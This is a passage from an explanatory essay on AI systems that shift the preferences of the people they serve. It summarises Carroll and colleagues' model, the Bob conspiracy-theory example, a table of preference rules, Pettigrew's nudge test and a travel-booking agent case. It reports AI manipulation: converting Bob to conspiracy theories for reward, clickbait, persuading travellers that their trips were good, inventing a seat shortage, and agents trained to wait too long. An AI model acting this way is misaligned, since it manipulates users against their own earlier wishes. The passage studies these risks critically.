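Carroll and colleagues describe the problem mathematically. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model for training agents with rewards. It specifies the situations an agent can face, the actions it can take, how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and the reward for each step. The usual model has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with

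R_θ(s, a, s′)

A person's rating of action a depends on the situation s, the situation s′ that results, and the person's cognitive state θ. The cognitive state includes anything that affects the rating, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. The agent's actions can change θ as well as s, so the same person can rate the same action differently.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will make him believe them. At first, Bob rates being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes them, he rates seeing more at 100. Suppose the AI scores each step by Bob's rating at the time. Over two steps, influencing him scores −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, influencing him scores 100, and leaving him alone scores 30. An AI that maximizes the total score and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert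 Bob, even though he didn't want it to at the start.

Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve this. An AI that considers only the next click has a reason to show clickbait, which pleases people briefly and disappoints them later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose ratings should count, and find a weakness in each:

| What the AI tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
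| Preferences at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Preferences at the end | The person's earlier objections count for nothing |
| Preferences at the start | People can't legitimately change their minds |
| Preferences the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on those preferences |
| Preferences at each moment, but without altering how they develop | The AI may hardly be able to do anything |
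| Preferences about the next step only | Clickbait, and a less capable AI |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences the person could come to have, each at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Sticking to a person's original preferences can harm them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable. An agent that held the parent to Monday's "second week", whatever happened afterwards, would make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

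A fourth example shows why no formula is likely to settle the matter. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. After exercising, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. Diana's numbers in the model are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, so a rule based only on the numbers must get one of the two cases wrong.

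Carroll and colleagues chose these small invented cases to show that each rule can fail, not to measure how often real systems fail. But the second rule resembles a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers. A travel agent trained on ratings that people give after booking would be rewarded both for finding good trips and for persuading people that their trips were good. The job experiment suggests that if the agent asked for a rating right after the choice, people would still be overrating what they had picked.

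### Asking is a kind of influence

Later work has extended this argument. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that most training methods assume that a reward function describes human preferences well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a population whose values change, rather than one user.

The most relevant paper on an agent's questions is *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which argues that asking people what they prefer helps to form the preference. For example, people judge the same medical treatment differently when they hear how many patients survive instead of how many die. The paper also cites evidence that making a choice changes later preferences most when the original ones were weak or uncertain. If so, an agent has the most influence over the people who most need time to decide.

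They conclude that designers should govern how AI systems affect people's preferences over time, so that people endorse the changes on reflection. This framework is untested, and it brings back the dispute about how much weight to give people's reflective judgments.

Carroll and colleagues discuss a more usable test for nudges, proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. A nudge is acceptable if the person would approve of it both before and after it has worked. Approval afterwards isn't enough, since Bob approves of his conversion. By this test, the agent may point out that the second week clashes with the camp, because the parent would welcome that both before and after. It must not invent a shortage of seats, even if the family later has a wonderful time.

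The last rule in the table extends this test to everything an agent does, and it may be too strict for ordinary use. A free hold on the fare passes because it leaves nobody worse off. A €15 hold fails because a traveller who then stays at home has lost €15, even though the hold was worth €125 on average. For small sums, the parent could solve this by agreeing to a budget in advance.

Designers can measure some of this influence by randomly varying which week the agent lists first, what time it asks and whether it mentions the price rise. If 65% of parents pick whichever week comes first, many of them are choosing based on the order rather than their own preference.

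### Why waiting isn't neutral

An agent can influence a person even by staying silent. Carroll and colleagues define influence against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, but they admit that "nothing" can be hard to define. For example, a parent who has handed over the booking no longer checks fares, so an agent that does nothing leaves them worse informed than if they had never had one.

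Preferences also change just because time passes. Kanwal and Tran describe how people plan to wait for a better reward while both rewards are far off, but want the earlier one once it is close. In March, a parent may sincerely prefer to save for a longer holiday in October, but by late June want to go in July instead. The agent therefore partly determines which answer it gets by choosing when to ask.

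Other people keep influencing the parent while the agent waits. The airline may send a countdown, and the grandmother's friends may tell her that Lisbon is unbearable in July. The delay may also make the parent doubt the trip.

Waiting can also decide the outcome, because the flight may sell out. If there is a 70% chance that the traveller will still want the trip and a 20% chance that the flight will sell out, an agent that waits has a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.2) of losing them a trip they wanted. This mistake may go unnoticed because there is no unwanted ticket to complain about. A company that counts only wrong purchases would therefore train its agent to wait too long.

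The agent can at least tell the parent that it is waiting and what could happen to the ticket in the meantime: "I haven't bought anything yet. The ticket is €300 today and will probably be about €330 on Friday, and there is roughly a one in ten chance that it sells out. A refundable one is €340 today, with a €30 fee if you cancel." That message will influence the parent too, but it gives them the figures the agent would use and lets them decide for themselves whether to wait.
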